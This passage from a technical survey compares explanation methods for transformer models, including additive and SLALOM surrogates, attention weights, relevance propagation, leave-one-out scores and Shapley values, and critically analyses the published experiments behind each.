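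All of these surrogates explain masked copies of one input, whereas a global surrogate describes how a model treats many different inputs. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, built global surrogates for six DeBERTa models, relatives of BERT. Each model graded school essays on one of three writing tasks for either expression or conventions (grammar and mechanics). Each task had about 12,700 essays.

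Hemenway and Wolfe described every essay with 61 measurements, such as average sentence length and vocabulary overlap between neighbouring sentences. They tried four ways of predicting DeBERTa's scores from these measurements.

| Surrogate | R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Linear model on six groups of features chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 |
| Linear model on clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
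| Linear model on at most eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest on the individual features | 0.81–0.95 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can represent thresholds and interactions. It had the highest R² for all six models, even though its figures come from essays excluded from its training, while those for the linear models come from the essays used to fit them.

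These results don't show that DeBERTa's scores are far from additive. The linear models used only a few averages or factors, whereas the forest used every feature. Hemenway and Wolfe say they cannot tell whether the forest's advantage came from curved relationships, interactions or the information lost in combining features. A linear model with all 61 features would have helped separate these explanations. Even an additive model with a separate curve for each feature could have beaten the small linear ones.

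Still, the researchers sensibly measured how well each surrogate reproduced DeBERTa's scores before interpreting its features, then applied SHAP only to the random forest. The top-ranked feature for all six models was a measure combining vocabulary overlap with the number of sentences. For conventions, features that one of the researchers had linked to the grading guidelines received only 12 to 18 per cent of the importance among the top 15. DeBERTa's scores may have reflected general writing quality, or the simple grammar measures may have missed what the model detected.

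An R² of 0.95 across essays also supports a weaker conclusion than the same R² across masks. Longer essays tend to differ from shorter ones in many ways, so a surrogate can predict DeBERTa's score from a feature that DeBERTa ignores. Masking avoids this problem by changing the input directly, although the altered text may be unnatural.

### Words, sentences and tasks

An additive surrogate may fit better when it masks whole sentences instead of words, because interactions between words in the same sentence, such as "never" and "fails", no longer add to its error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower linear datamodeling scores with words than with sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, which makes it harder to fit with few masked copies, or that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. But they tested words on DROP and sentences on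 other datasets, so the different questions may also have affected the scores.

In Kang and colleagues' results, the task seems to matter at least as much as whether the input is split into words or sentences. With 32 to 63 parts, the best additive fit had an R² of 0.68 for words in film reviews, compared with 0.45 for sentences in HotpotQA and 0.29 for words in DROP, two question-answering tasks given to the same language model. A review usually contains many separate hints about the writer's opinion, and their effects can add up. A multi-step question may need one sentence to identify a person and another to give that person's birthplace, and neither is much use alone. However, a different and much smaller model classified the reviews, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

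HotpotQA appears in the evidence both for and against additive surrogates, partly because the studies use different measures. For the best additive fit, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs is the square root of R², so an R² of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of 0.73. Such a surrogate leaves almost half of the variance unexplained but still puts the masked copies in roughly the right order, which is what the linear datamodeling score measures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used a larger model and deleted sentences instead of replacing their words.

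### Where an additive fit is enough

Additive surrogates are well suited to finding a few influential passages in a long context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's response. The injected text received the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, the injected text ranked first in 90 per cent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of 22 computer-generated ones. A person can then read the flagged sentence, so the size of its score hardly matters.

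On two question-answering datasets, Llama-3-8B also answered more accurately when Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave it only the context sentences that had scored highest for its first answer, and it judged its own answers better with those sentences than with the whole context. Neither use requires the surrogate to predict exact probabilities.

An additive fit is often adequate for short sentiment texts, where it reproduces over 80 per cent of the variance in the model's output. It poorly predicts how a multi-step answer would change if someone removed half of the passage supporting it. It can also mislead when two documents contain the same information, because each can receive a low score even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

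Users can check how well a surrogate reproduces the model's output for a particular text by fitting it to some randomly masked copies and calculating R² on 100 others. The estimate is rough, but it easily distinguishes 0.9 from 0.3. If the user only cares about the effect of removing one or two parts, the test copies should have only one or two parts masked, since a surrogate that predicts poorly when half the text is masked may still predict those small changes accurately.

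## Surrogates that add attention-like weighting

If additive surrogates fit transformers badly because they lack a softmax, a surrogate with a softmax should fit better. Leemann and colleagues designed one, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), and how well it fits is the most direct test of their explanation.

### Two scores per token

SLALOM gives each token a value v and an importance s, and predicts the log-odds of a text as a weighted average of the values:

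F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

A token's value is the predicted log-odds for a text that contains only that token. Its importance determines how much weight that value gets relative to the values of other tokens. Raising a token's importance by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to any other token's, by about 2.7. Adding the same number to every importance doesn't change the weights, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances, for example at 0.

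SLALOM reproduces the two-word classifier's output for every non-empty text, including the three-word texts on which additive scores failed, with values of 2 for "good" and 0 for "the" and equal importances. For the four-layer BERT, SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0, whereas the additive model was off by 2.6.

Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM if its embeddings and attention heads have at least three dimensions. Their construction puts the importance in the query instead of the key, which would make all attention weights equal, but swapping the two fixes the error. The theorem doesn't show that trained transformers behave like a SLALOM. Transformers can also represent a constant, which would be a useless surrogate, so the case for SLALOM depends on how well it fits trained models.

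### How to find the scores

If a model follows a SLALOM exactly, 2|V| − 1 runs are enough to find all its scores, where |V| is the number of distinct tokens. The first |V| runs use one token each, and each output is that token's value. The other runs use pairs, each combining a token with a reference token of different value. Let a be the output for the token alone, b the output for the reference alone, and c the output for the pair. The token's share of the attention in the pair is

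g = (c − b) / (a − b)

and its importance exceeds the reference's by log[g/(1 − g)]. (The published proof has the sign of this difference reversed.) If a is 3, b is 0 and c is 2, the token has two-thirds of the attention and its importance is higher by 0.69. A text with 20 distinct tokens needs 39 runs, compared with over a million for exact Shapley values.

This procedure is numerically unstable on real models, as the formula for g shows. If the model outputs 1.1 for the first token alone and 1.0 for the second alone, an output of 1.05 for the pair means equal attention, but 1.09 means that the first token gets nine times as much as the second. An output of 1.2 would make g equal to 2, which no pair of importances can produce.

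Leemann and colleagues therefore fit the scores to thousands of altered texts. One of their two methods, SLALOM-eff, draws random pairs of tokens from the text, runs the model on these two-token inputs, and adjusts all the scores by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. The short inputs make it fast, but they don't resemble real reviews.

SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five random tokens from the full text and alternates between two least-squares problems. One holds the importances s fixed, which makes the prediction linear in the values, so ordinary regression can find them. The other holds the values fixed and multiplies both sides of the prediction equation by the softmax's denominator, which gives equations that are linear in exp(s).

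### A comparison on the same texts

The clearest evidence for the diagnosis comes from the experiment with a ten-word vocabulary, where SLALOM had lower errors than a linear model fitted to the same 10,000 texts. The table lists the mean squared errors by architecture for models with 1, 2, 6 and 12 layers.

| Transformer | Linear model | SLALOM | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.26–0.51 | 0.07–0.24 | 53–72% |
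| DistilBERT | 0.28–0.51 | 0.11–0.28 | 45–62% |
| GPT-2 | 0.20–0.33 | 0.17–0.22 | 11–34% |

The gain may be smaller on GPT-2 because GPT-2 predicts from the last token instead of a fixed start token. The attention a word receives can then depend on which word comes last. SLALOM cannot represent this dependence because it gives each token a single importance score.

SLALOM has 19 free parameters here and the linear model about half as many, so some of the gain could come from SLALOM's extra flexibility. Leemann and colleagues also fitted an additive model with 300 weights, one for each word at each of 30 positions, and it did worse than both, with errors of 0.43 to 0.72. But the linear model is a special case of this larger model, so a plain least-squares fit of the larger model to 10,000 texts should have done about as well or better. Its poor result is probably due to the LASSO penalty used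 to stabilise the fit, so it is weak evidence of the limits of additive models.

### Predicting the effect of deletions

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70 per cent lower than that of LRP, the next-best method. LRP and the other surrogates had similar errors, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that this level of error may be the lowest a linear surrogate can achieve.

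However, the methods used different information. SLALOM-fidel was fitted to copies of the text with up to five random deletions, which closely resemble the test. LRP, gradients and integrated gradients are not fitted to copies with deletions. LIME and Kernel SHAP are, but Leemann and colleagues do not report which deletions they used for these two methods. In their standard forms, both also use copies with most of the text missing. The comparison does not include a linear model fitted to the same copies as SLALOM-fidel, which would have shown how much the softmax adds.

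This difference matters most for SHAP. Suppose a classifier attends equally to 200 words, one with a value of 2 and the rest with a value of 1. Deleting the word with value 2 lowers the output by 0.005, but its Shapley value is 0.034, about seven times as much, because Shapley values also count the word's much larger effects when few other words are present. A linear surrogate trained only on copies with few words deleted would score the word at about 0.005.

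The softmax itself makes little difference when only a few tokens are deleted from a long text. Leemann and colleagues give an average length of 200 tokens in another experiment. If ten of 200 equally weighted tokens are removed, the deletion formula for a single attention layer gives a change in output only about 5 per cent larger than additive scores predict. The additive scores' error would be about 0.3 per cent of the squared change, so a softmax could improve on them very little. Unless the reviews in this test were much shorter, or a few tokens held most of the attention, much of the 70 per cent reduction probably comes from other sources, such as the copies SLALOM-fidel learned from. The result is good evidence that SLALOM-fidel predicts the effects of small deletions well, but weaker evidence that the softmax is the reason.

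SLALOM-fidel can also predict the effects of deletions well without finding meaningful values and importances. Suppose the output is 1 and deleting a word lowers it by 0.1. An attention weight of 0.05 and a value of 2.9 would explain this, but so would a weight of 0.01 and a value of 10.9. Deleting several words together can help distinguish these explanations, but only slightly when the text is long.

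This may be why SLALOM-fidel's values agreed less than SLALOM-eff's with the word weights of a simple classifier based on word counts. The average rank correlation over three models was 0.51 for SLALOM-fidel and 0.64 for SLALOM-eff. This is only a rough check, because the classifier's weights are not ground truth for a transformer.

### Recovering a known rule

Leemann and colleagues tested whether fitting SLALOM to a trained transformer recovers known scores. They created texts of up to 30 words from a 200-word vocabulary and drew the labels from a SLALOM with those scores. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and fitted SLALOM to the trained models. The recovered scores had a mean squared error of at most 0.017, and the log-odds predicted from them had an error of at most 0.0002.

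The same architectures had failed to learn a sum of word weights, but they were trained on only 25,000 samples of that additive rule, compared with 400,000 of the SLALOM rule. The SLALOM texts were also spread evenly in length from 1 to 30 words, while most of the additive texts had between 10 and 20. A fairer comparison would have given the additive rule the same amount of training and the same range of lengths.

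Transformers can learn to add when the input length is fixed. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a one-layer, one-head transformer with 760 parameters that learned to add and subtract integers from −9 to 9. Its error was close to zero even on pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. Every input has three tokens, and masking replaces a token instead of deleting it, so the number of attention shares never changes. This fits the earlier conclusion that varying length is the obstacle to addition.

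SLALOM's recovery property helps a scientist learn about the data only if the labels follow a weighted average. If they follow a sum, SLALOM may describe the transformer well and still misdescribe the data.

### Run times

Leemann and colleagues timed the explanation of one prediction by a small six-layer model, using 5,000 altered copies for each surrogate.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 |
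| Integrated gradients | 0.02 |
| LRP | 0.02 |
| SLALOM-eff | 2.03 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 3.77 |
| LIME | 3.93 |
| SHAP | 11.56 |

SLALOM-fidel had the lowest error on deletions but takes about as long as LIME. SLALOM-eff, the fast version, has a larger speed advantage on bigger models because it runs them on two tokens instead of a whole review. For BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, SLALOM-eff took 0.62 seconds with 1,000 copies, compared with 15.73 for LIME and 25.04 for SHAP.

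### Reducing two scores to one

Some uses, such as highlighting words, need one number per token. Leemann and colleagues obtain it by imagining that a token can be partly present. They multiply exp(s) for each token by a weight λ, which is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent, and take the derivative of the output with respect to λ. At full presence, this is

αᵢ (vᵢ − F)

where F is the output for the full text. The same expression appeared in the gradient of a single attention layer. Leemann and colleagues then state that the derivative is proportional to vᵢ exp(sᵢ), and they rank tokens by this simpler score. But this step drops F, so it is valid only if F is 0.

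A two-token text shows that the rankings can differ. The weighted average of the values is 10/9, or about 1.11.

| Token | v | exp(s) | Derivative | Published score | Fall in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | −0.10 | 8 | −0.89 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.11 |

The published score ranks the first token far above the second, although deleting the first raises the output. The derivative gives the right order and signs.

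Up to a factor that all tokens share, the published score equals αᵢvᵢ, which is the effect of replacing the token with a placeholder that has value 0 and receives the same attention, rather than deleting it. However, SLALOM's own fitting routines delete tokens, and for deletion, the F missing from the score matters most when the model is confident.

In deletion tests, the published score still does about as well as SHAP. Leemann and colleagues observed that values and importances are correlated in real data, which probably makes reversals like this one less common. Anyone who has fitted a SLALOM can easily calculate the correct derivative, so there is no reason to use the shortcut for deletion.

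### What SLALOM cannot represent

SLALOM's output is a weighted average of word values, so it cannot represent a phrase that is more positive or more negative than all of its words. In the earlier example of "never" and "fails", the log-odds were 1 without either word, −2 with either one alone, and 2 with both. To match the first three outputs, SLALOM must give each word a value below −2, so adding both can only lower the output. Surrogates with explicit interaction terms can represent such a pair.

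SLALOM also ignores word order. "5 − 3" and "3 − 5" contain the same tokens, so one set of scores gives both the same output. The small arithmetic transformer, however, gives about 2 for the first and −2 for the second. Fitting new scores for each text avoids this conflict, but each token still has the same value and importance regardless of the tokens around it.

The main experiments on real text used sentiment classifiers with two or six layers and between 31 and 124 million parameters, each trained on 5,000 reviews. For larger models, Leemann and colleagues measured only plausibility rather than faithfulness, by testing whether the scores picked out words that people had highlighted in restaurant reviews. On BLOOM, the AUROC was 0.71 for importances and 0.74 for values, where 0.5 is chance. On Mamba, a non-transformer language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it was 0.44 for importances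 and 0.62 for values. They also applied SLALOM to two GPT-4 models through OpenAI's interface, but only as a demonstration.

Mamba's low importance score fits the idea that SLALOM captures something specific to attention. However, SLALOM also beat LIME and SHAP in deletion tests on a simple network without attention, so a surrogate can do well on these tests without matching the model's architecture. Leemann and colleagues recommend SLALOM only for models known to have attention-like behaviour.

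### Later work

Leemann and colleagues published the final version of their SLALOM paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Independent tests of SLALOM are hard to find. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey named two other methods as standard for transformers: attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, and a form of relevance propagation.

Gupta's *Using Novel Phrase-Level Explanations in a Softmax-Linked Additive Explainability Model for Transformers*, a school science project, extends the approach by giving each phrase its own value and importance, which would allow "not good" to have a negative value. Merging existing token scores cannot achieve this. If a phrase's exp(s) is the sum of its tokens' exp(s) and its value is the weighted average of their values, the predictions for removing whole phrases stay exactly the same. Refitting the scores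 for phrases can improve those predictions, and Gupta reports higher fidelity with fewer units to read, but a science-fair poster is weak evidence for this.

Other researchers take the weights from inside the model instead of fitting them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) keeps a linear surrogate but uses the model's attention weights as its features. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines each attention weight with the value vector it multiplies. On school mathematics problems and other datasets, these combined scores predicted the effect of removing tokens better than raw attention did. This result supports SLALOM's premise that a token's weight and its content both matter, but it does not test whether a fixed pair of scores can summarise a whole transformer.

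### Reading two scores

The second score can add information that a single score leaves out. In one review, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but very low importance, so the word has some effect alone but almost none alongside other words. Leemann and colleagues also examined about 1,200 tokens from 15 film reviews. Among those with high importance, they found strongly negative values for several words that are not obviously negative, such as "somehow", "probably" and "surprised". Using these words in four small edits, they changed BERT's classification of a review from positive to negative while leaving its content essentially unchanged. This test is small because it covers only one edited review, but it checks the explanation against the model's behaviour.

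SLALOM's two scores are also easy to misread. A word with a value of 1 is favourable on its own, but it lowers the output in a review with log-odds of 2. To predict the effect of deleting a word, a reader needs its value, its share of the attention and the output for the whole review. With more than two classes, the reader must also interpret a separate value for each token in every class. Leemann and colleagues did not test how well people understand the scores, leaving that to future work.

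SLALOM's extra score is hard to justify for small deletions from a long text, because a linear surrogate fitted to such deletions may do nearly as well. The score is more useful when a text is short or much of it may be deleted, because the remaining tokens' attention shares then change substantially. But the published test on real reviews deletes at most ten tokens, so it does not show how well SLALOM predicts the effect of removing half of a long review.

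## Comparisons with attention weights, between methods and between runs

Researchers often judge an explanation by comparing it with another, checking whether attention weights match gradients, whether LIME matches SHAP, or whether a method gives the same scores twice. These comparisons don't require knowing the right answer, but they give only limited evidence about whether an explanation is correct. If two explanations estimate the same quantity and their scores for a word differ by 0.4, at least one of them is off by 0.2 or more. If the scores agree, both could still be far off. Explanations that estimate different quantities can also disagree when both are right. For example, the Shapley value of "good" in the text "the good" is 1.5, while the effect of deleting the word is 1.

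### Attention and gradients

Jain and Wallace (2019) began the dispute over attention weights with a comparison of this kind in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained models in which a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, passes one vector per word to a single attention layer. They then compared each word's attention weight with the size of its gradient and with the change in output when they deleted the word.

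They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two explanations put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives averages, shown as a range where the two classes differ. In the last column, a simple layer that processes each word separately replaces the BiLSTM.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no BiLSTM |
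|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Gradients and deletion effects correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and Wallace do not treat either measure as ground truth, and they admit that the level of correlation an explanation should reach is subjective.

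The BiLSTM lowers the agreement because it mixes each word's information into the vectors of other words. A word can then affect the output through the attention weight on its neighbour. Without the BiLSTM, some of the agreement comes from how Jain and Wallace calculated gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so each gradient is the word's attention weight multiplied by a factor for the word's content.

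### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found a very different set of weights, focused on "was", that gave the same probability. For each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The weights they found often differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. The main exception was notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where different weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words decided it.

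It is easy to find different attention weights that give the same prediction, because many different weighted averages have the same value. Suppose three words have readouts of 3, 1 and −1, where a word's readout is the output the model would give if that word received all the attention. Weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. But if the first word is removed and the other weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the output falls by 1.64 with the first set of weights and by only 0.22 with the second. Two sets of weights that give the same prediction for the full text can therefore make the model respond differently when the text changes. The choice of weights stops mattering only if the readouts are nearly equal, which can happen when a BiLSTM has spread the same information over the whole text.

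Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no trained model produced Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace searched for these weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't refute it.

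They first checked whether the models needed attention. With equal weights on every position, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. Shuffling the weights will change little if a model doesn't need them. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped two news datasets from the later tests.

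They then trained rival models to make the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. On IMDB, one rival matched the original's F1 score although its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. On most datasets, however, increasing the difference in attention made the predictions match less closely than expected from the text-by-text search.

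In the last test, a simple network scored each word without seeing its neighbours, then averaged the scores using weights from another source. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
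| Rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights carry real information about which words matter. But that information is about the task, and weights that help a different network predict the labels may not show which words the LSTM used. The rival models are also evidence for part of Jain and Wallace's case, because they predict about as well as the originals while their attention is a poor guide to which words matter. A user who sees only the accuracy and the attention weights can't tell which kind of model they have. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that these results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of a model.

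### Removing the attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They checked only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the last attention layer by importance, and ignored the original words. They set a vector's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the model. The models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

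Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, the predicted class stayed the same after either removal for 84 to 90 per cent of documents. Serrano and Smith then ranked the vectors by attention weight and by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and removed them in order until the class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight was often slightly better still. In models without such a network, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

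The formula for deletion from a single attention layer explains this. The effect of removing a vector depends on its weight and on how far its readout lies from the output. Attention omits the readout and the gradient omits the weight, while their product includes both.

### What changes in a transformer

None of these three studies tested a transformer. A transformer mixes information between words in every layer, so the problem with BiLSTMs could be expected to carry over, and later evidence mostly suggests that it does. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) used both LSTMs and transformer-based models, and forced the attention to concentrate on fewer positions. This did not reveal a small set of important inputs, and the models seemed to respond by mixing more context into each vector. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured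 how well attention rollout matched the effect of masking single tokens in BERT. The average correlation was 0.08 on film-review sentences and 0.04 on IMDB.

Researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends this use for legal cases with Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention need only be one explanation among several. One could make the same argument for almost any set of scores. The paper also removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks whether the prediction changes, which is much better evidence.

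### Attention flow and Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to give attention the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim that attention weights are not the Shapley values of any game if some tokens receive more attention than others. In the game they analyse, the payoff is the total attention among the tokens present. Each token's weights sum to 1, and if a token is missing, the others redistribute the weight they gave it. Each token that attends to others therefore adds exactly 1 to the total, so its Shapley value is 1 however much attention it receives.

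Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reach the opposite result for attention flow, a method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. It treats the transformer as a network of pipes, with a node for each token in each layer and the attention weights as the pipes' capacities. An algorithm finds the largest total flow the network can carry. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the flow out of each token is its Shapley value when all the players are tokens in one layer and the payoff is the flow through the tokens present.

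The two results differ because their payoffs change differently when a token is removed. For attention flow, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate the flow once, on the full network, and removing a token only subtracts its amount. The payoff is then a sum of fixed amounts, and each token's Shapley value is its own amount, so any list of numbers can be Shapley values. Under the same rule, attention weights would be Shapley values too. Two tokens that receive total attention of 1.2 and 0.8 would have Shapley values of 1.2 and 0.8. The claim that no game fits attention weights is therefore too strong.

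*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the method to transformers with a decoder, calls the correspondence with Shapley values trivial. It adds that the earlier construction may divide the flow unequally between tokens with the same role, which Shapley values never do. More importantly, the payoff is an amount of attention, not the model's prediction. A token with a readout of 0 can carry a large flow, so the guarantees do not establish which tokens changed the output.

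Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also claim that leave-one-out scores are almost never Shapley values. The two are equal when a model is purely additive, because each word then has the same effect whatever other words are present. If they differ under the same removal rule, the model has interactions. Disagreement between the two methods is useful here because both quantities have exact definitions and the reason they differ is clear.

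### Disagreement between methods

Most comparisons between methods are harder to interpret. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that post-hoc methods and attention agreed little with one another, particularly for DistilBERT, and argued that rank correlation between explanations doesn't measure their quality. Other researchers had cited closer agreement with a few established methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. But attention weights that match integrated gradients more closely also reproduce any errors in that method.

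Rank correlation also gives every pair of words equal weight, even pairs that hardly matter. Suppose two explanations of a 20-word text put the same three words on top in the same order and rank the other 17 at random. Of the 190 pairs, the 54 that include a top word are always ordered the same way in both explanations, while the other 136 agree as often as they disagree on average, so τ is about 0.28. If the explanations instead differ only in reversing the order of the top three words, τ is 0.97. A user who wants the main reasons for a prediction would probably prefer the first kind of agreement. Equal weighting can't explain all of the low values in the attention dispute, however. In an IMDB review of 179 words, agreement on the top three words alone would give a τ of only about 0.03, so the reported 0.44 reflects some agreement further down the list.

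Methods can agree and still describe the model badly, as SHAP and two gradient methods did in Xie and Al-Moubayed's test on GPT-2. Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, because LIME, gradients and SHAP fit different altered inputs. Part of the difference between LIME and gradients on an attention layer follows from their formulas.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

Comparing two methods is more informative when one is meant to approximate the other. Some researchers want to use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a fast substitute for leave-one-out, because LRP needs only one backward pass while leave-one-out needs an extra run of the model for every token.

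You et al. tested two versions of LRP for transformers. The versions differ in how they pass relevance back through the product of attention weights and value vectors in an attention layer. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and gives all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax.

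Splitting relevance equally makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. prove this with the product of the inputs 2, 3 and 4. The table also lists the Shapley values, calculated with missing inputs set to 0.

| Input | LRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | LRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 8 |

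Setting any input to 0 lowers the output from 24 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24. Both networks compute the same product, but their LRP scores differ. This might be acceptable in an explanation of how a network computes its output, but it means LRP can't exactly measure how the output responds to changes, because that response is identical in both networks.

The same problem appeared in two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. They had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other and close to 0 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but those scores correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so consistency between equivalent networks does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. These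 networks had no softmax, however. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax separates the two multiplications and prevents this reordering, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about models such as BERT.

You et al. also tested BERT itself. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its separation. Separation compares the model's output when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first with its output when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, and a larger value is better.

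| Method | Correlation, film-review sentences | Separation, film-review sentences | Correlation, IMDB | Separation, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP matched leave-one-out much better, which suggests that much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out comes from passing relevance through the softmax. That step relies on a linear approximation around the observed attention, and removing a token is a large change whose effect the approximation can miss. Skipping the step in only the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation to 0.55. On IMDB, the two versions were almost equally far from leave-one-out.

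The separation results show why a low correlation with leave-one-out isn't enough to reject a method. On IMDB, both versions of LRP separated important from unimportant tokens about twice as well as leave-one-out did. That test removed 16 tokens at a time. Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing one token, but that effect may be very small in a long review with plenty of repeated evidence, so its scores can be a poor guide to larger deletions.

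### Different scores from the same method

LIME and most versions of SHAP draw random masks or feature orders, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. Both runs estimate the same quantity, so if their scores differ, at least one is wrong.

A common way to approximate a Shapley value is to average a word's effect over random orders. For "good" in the two-word text, the effect is 2 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so an estimate from a single order has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.1 with 25 random orders and 0.01 with 2,500. If a word's score changes sign between runs, the sign isn't reliable enough to interpret.

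Fixing the random seed makes LIME return identical scores every time, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Drawing more masks makes the scores more accurate estimates of the best additive fit, but it can't eliminate the difference between that fit and the model.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight LSTMs from different random starting points, the attention weights stayed similar on film-review sentences but varied widely on hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis. The models themselves may have differed, so this variation does not necessarily mean that any explanation was wrong. Caraker and colleagues' theorem about correlated features also concerns variation between retrained models.

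### When the model's answer is random

A chatbot adds another source of noise, because it usually draws its words at random and can answer the same prompt differently. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which properties of Shapley values survive this. They compared four methods:

- Shapley values that request a new answer for every comparison
- Shapley values that store one answer per mask and reuse it
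- A sliding window, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time, keeps all other parts in the prompt, and averages over the windows
- Leave-one-out

The table lists the guarantees that Naudot and colleagues report.

| Method | Scores sum to the total effect | Parts with equal effects score equally | Parts with no effect score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answers | no | yes | yes |
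| Shapley, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The sum fails if the model generates a new answer each time a mask is used, because the calculation both adds and subtracts the output for each intermediate mask. With two parts, the output for the first part alone enters once with a factor of ½ and once with −½. If the two answers have values of 0.6 and 0.8, these terms leave an error of −0.1. Storing and reusing each answer makes the terms cancel exactly and saves time, since ten parts then require 1,024 answers instead of 10,240.

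The guarantees in the last two columns are weaker than they seem, because they apply only if the observed outputs happen to be equal in every comparison. Naudot and colleagues do not claim that this is likely. Even if a model completely ignores a word, the prompts with and without it produce separate random answers, perhaps with values of 0.7 and 0.9, so the word will usually get a nonzero score. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the two prompts are different masks, each with its own stored answer. Naudot and colleagues also warn that stored answers can make the model look less random to users than it is.

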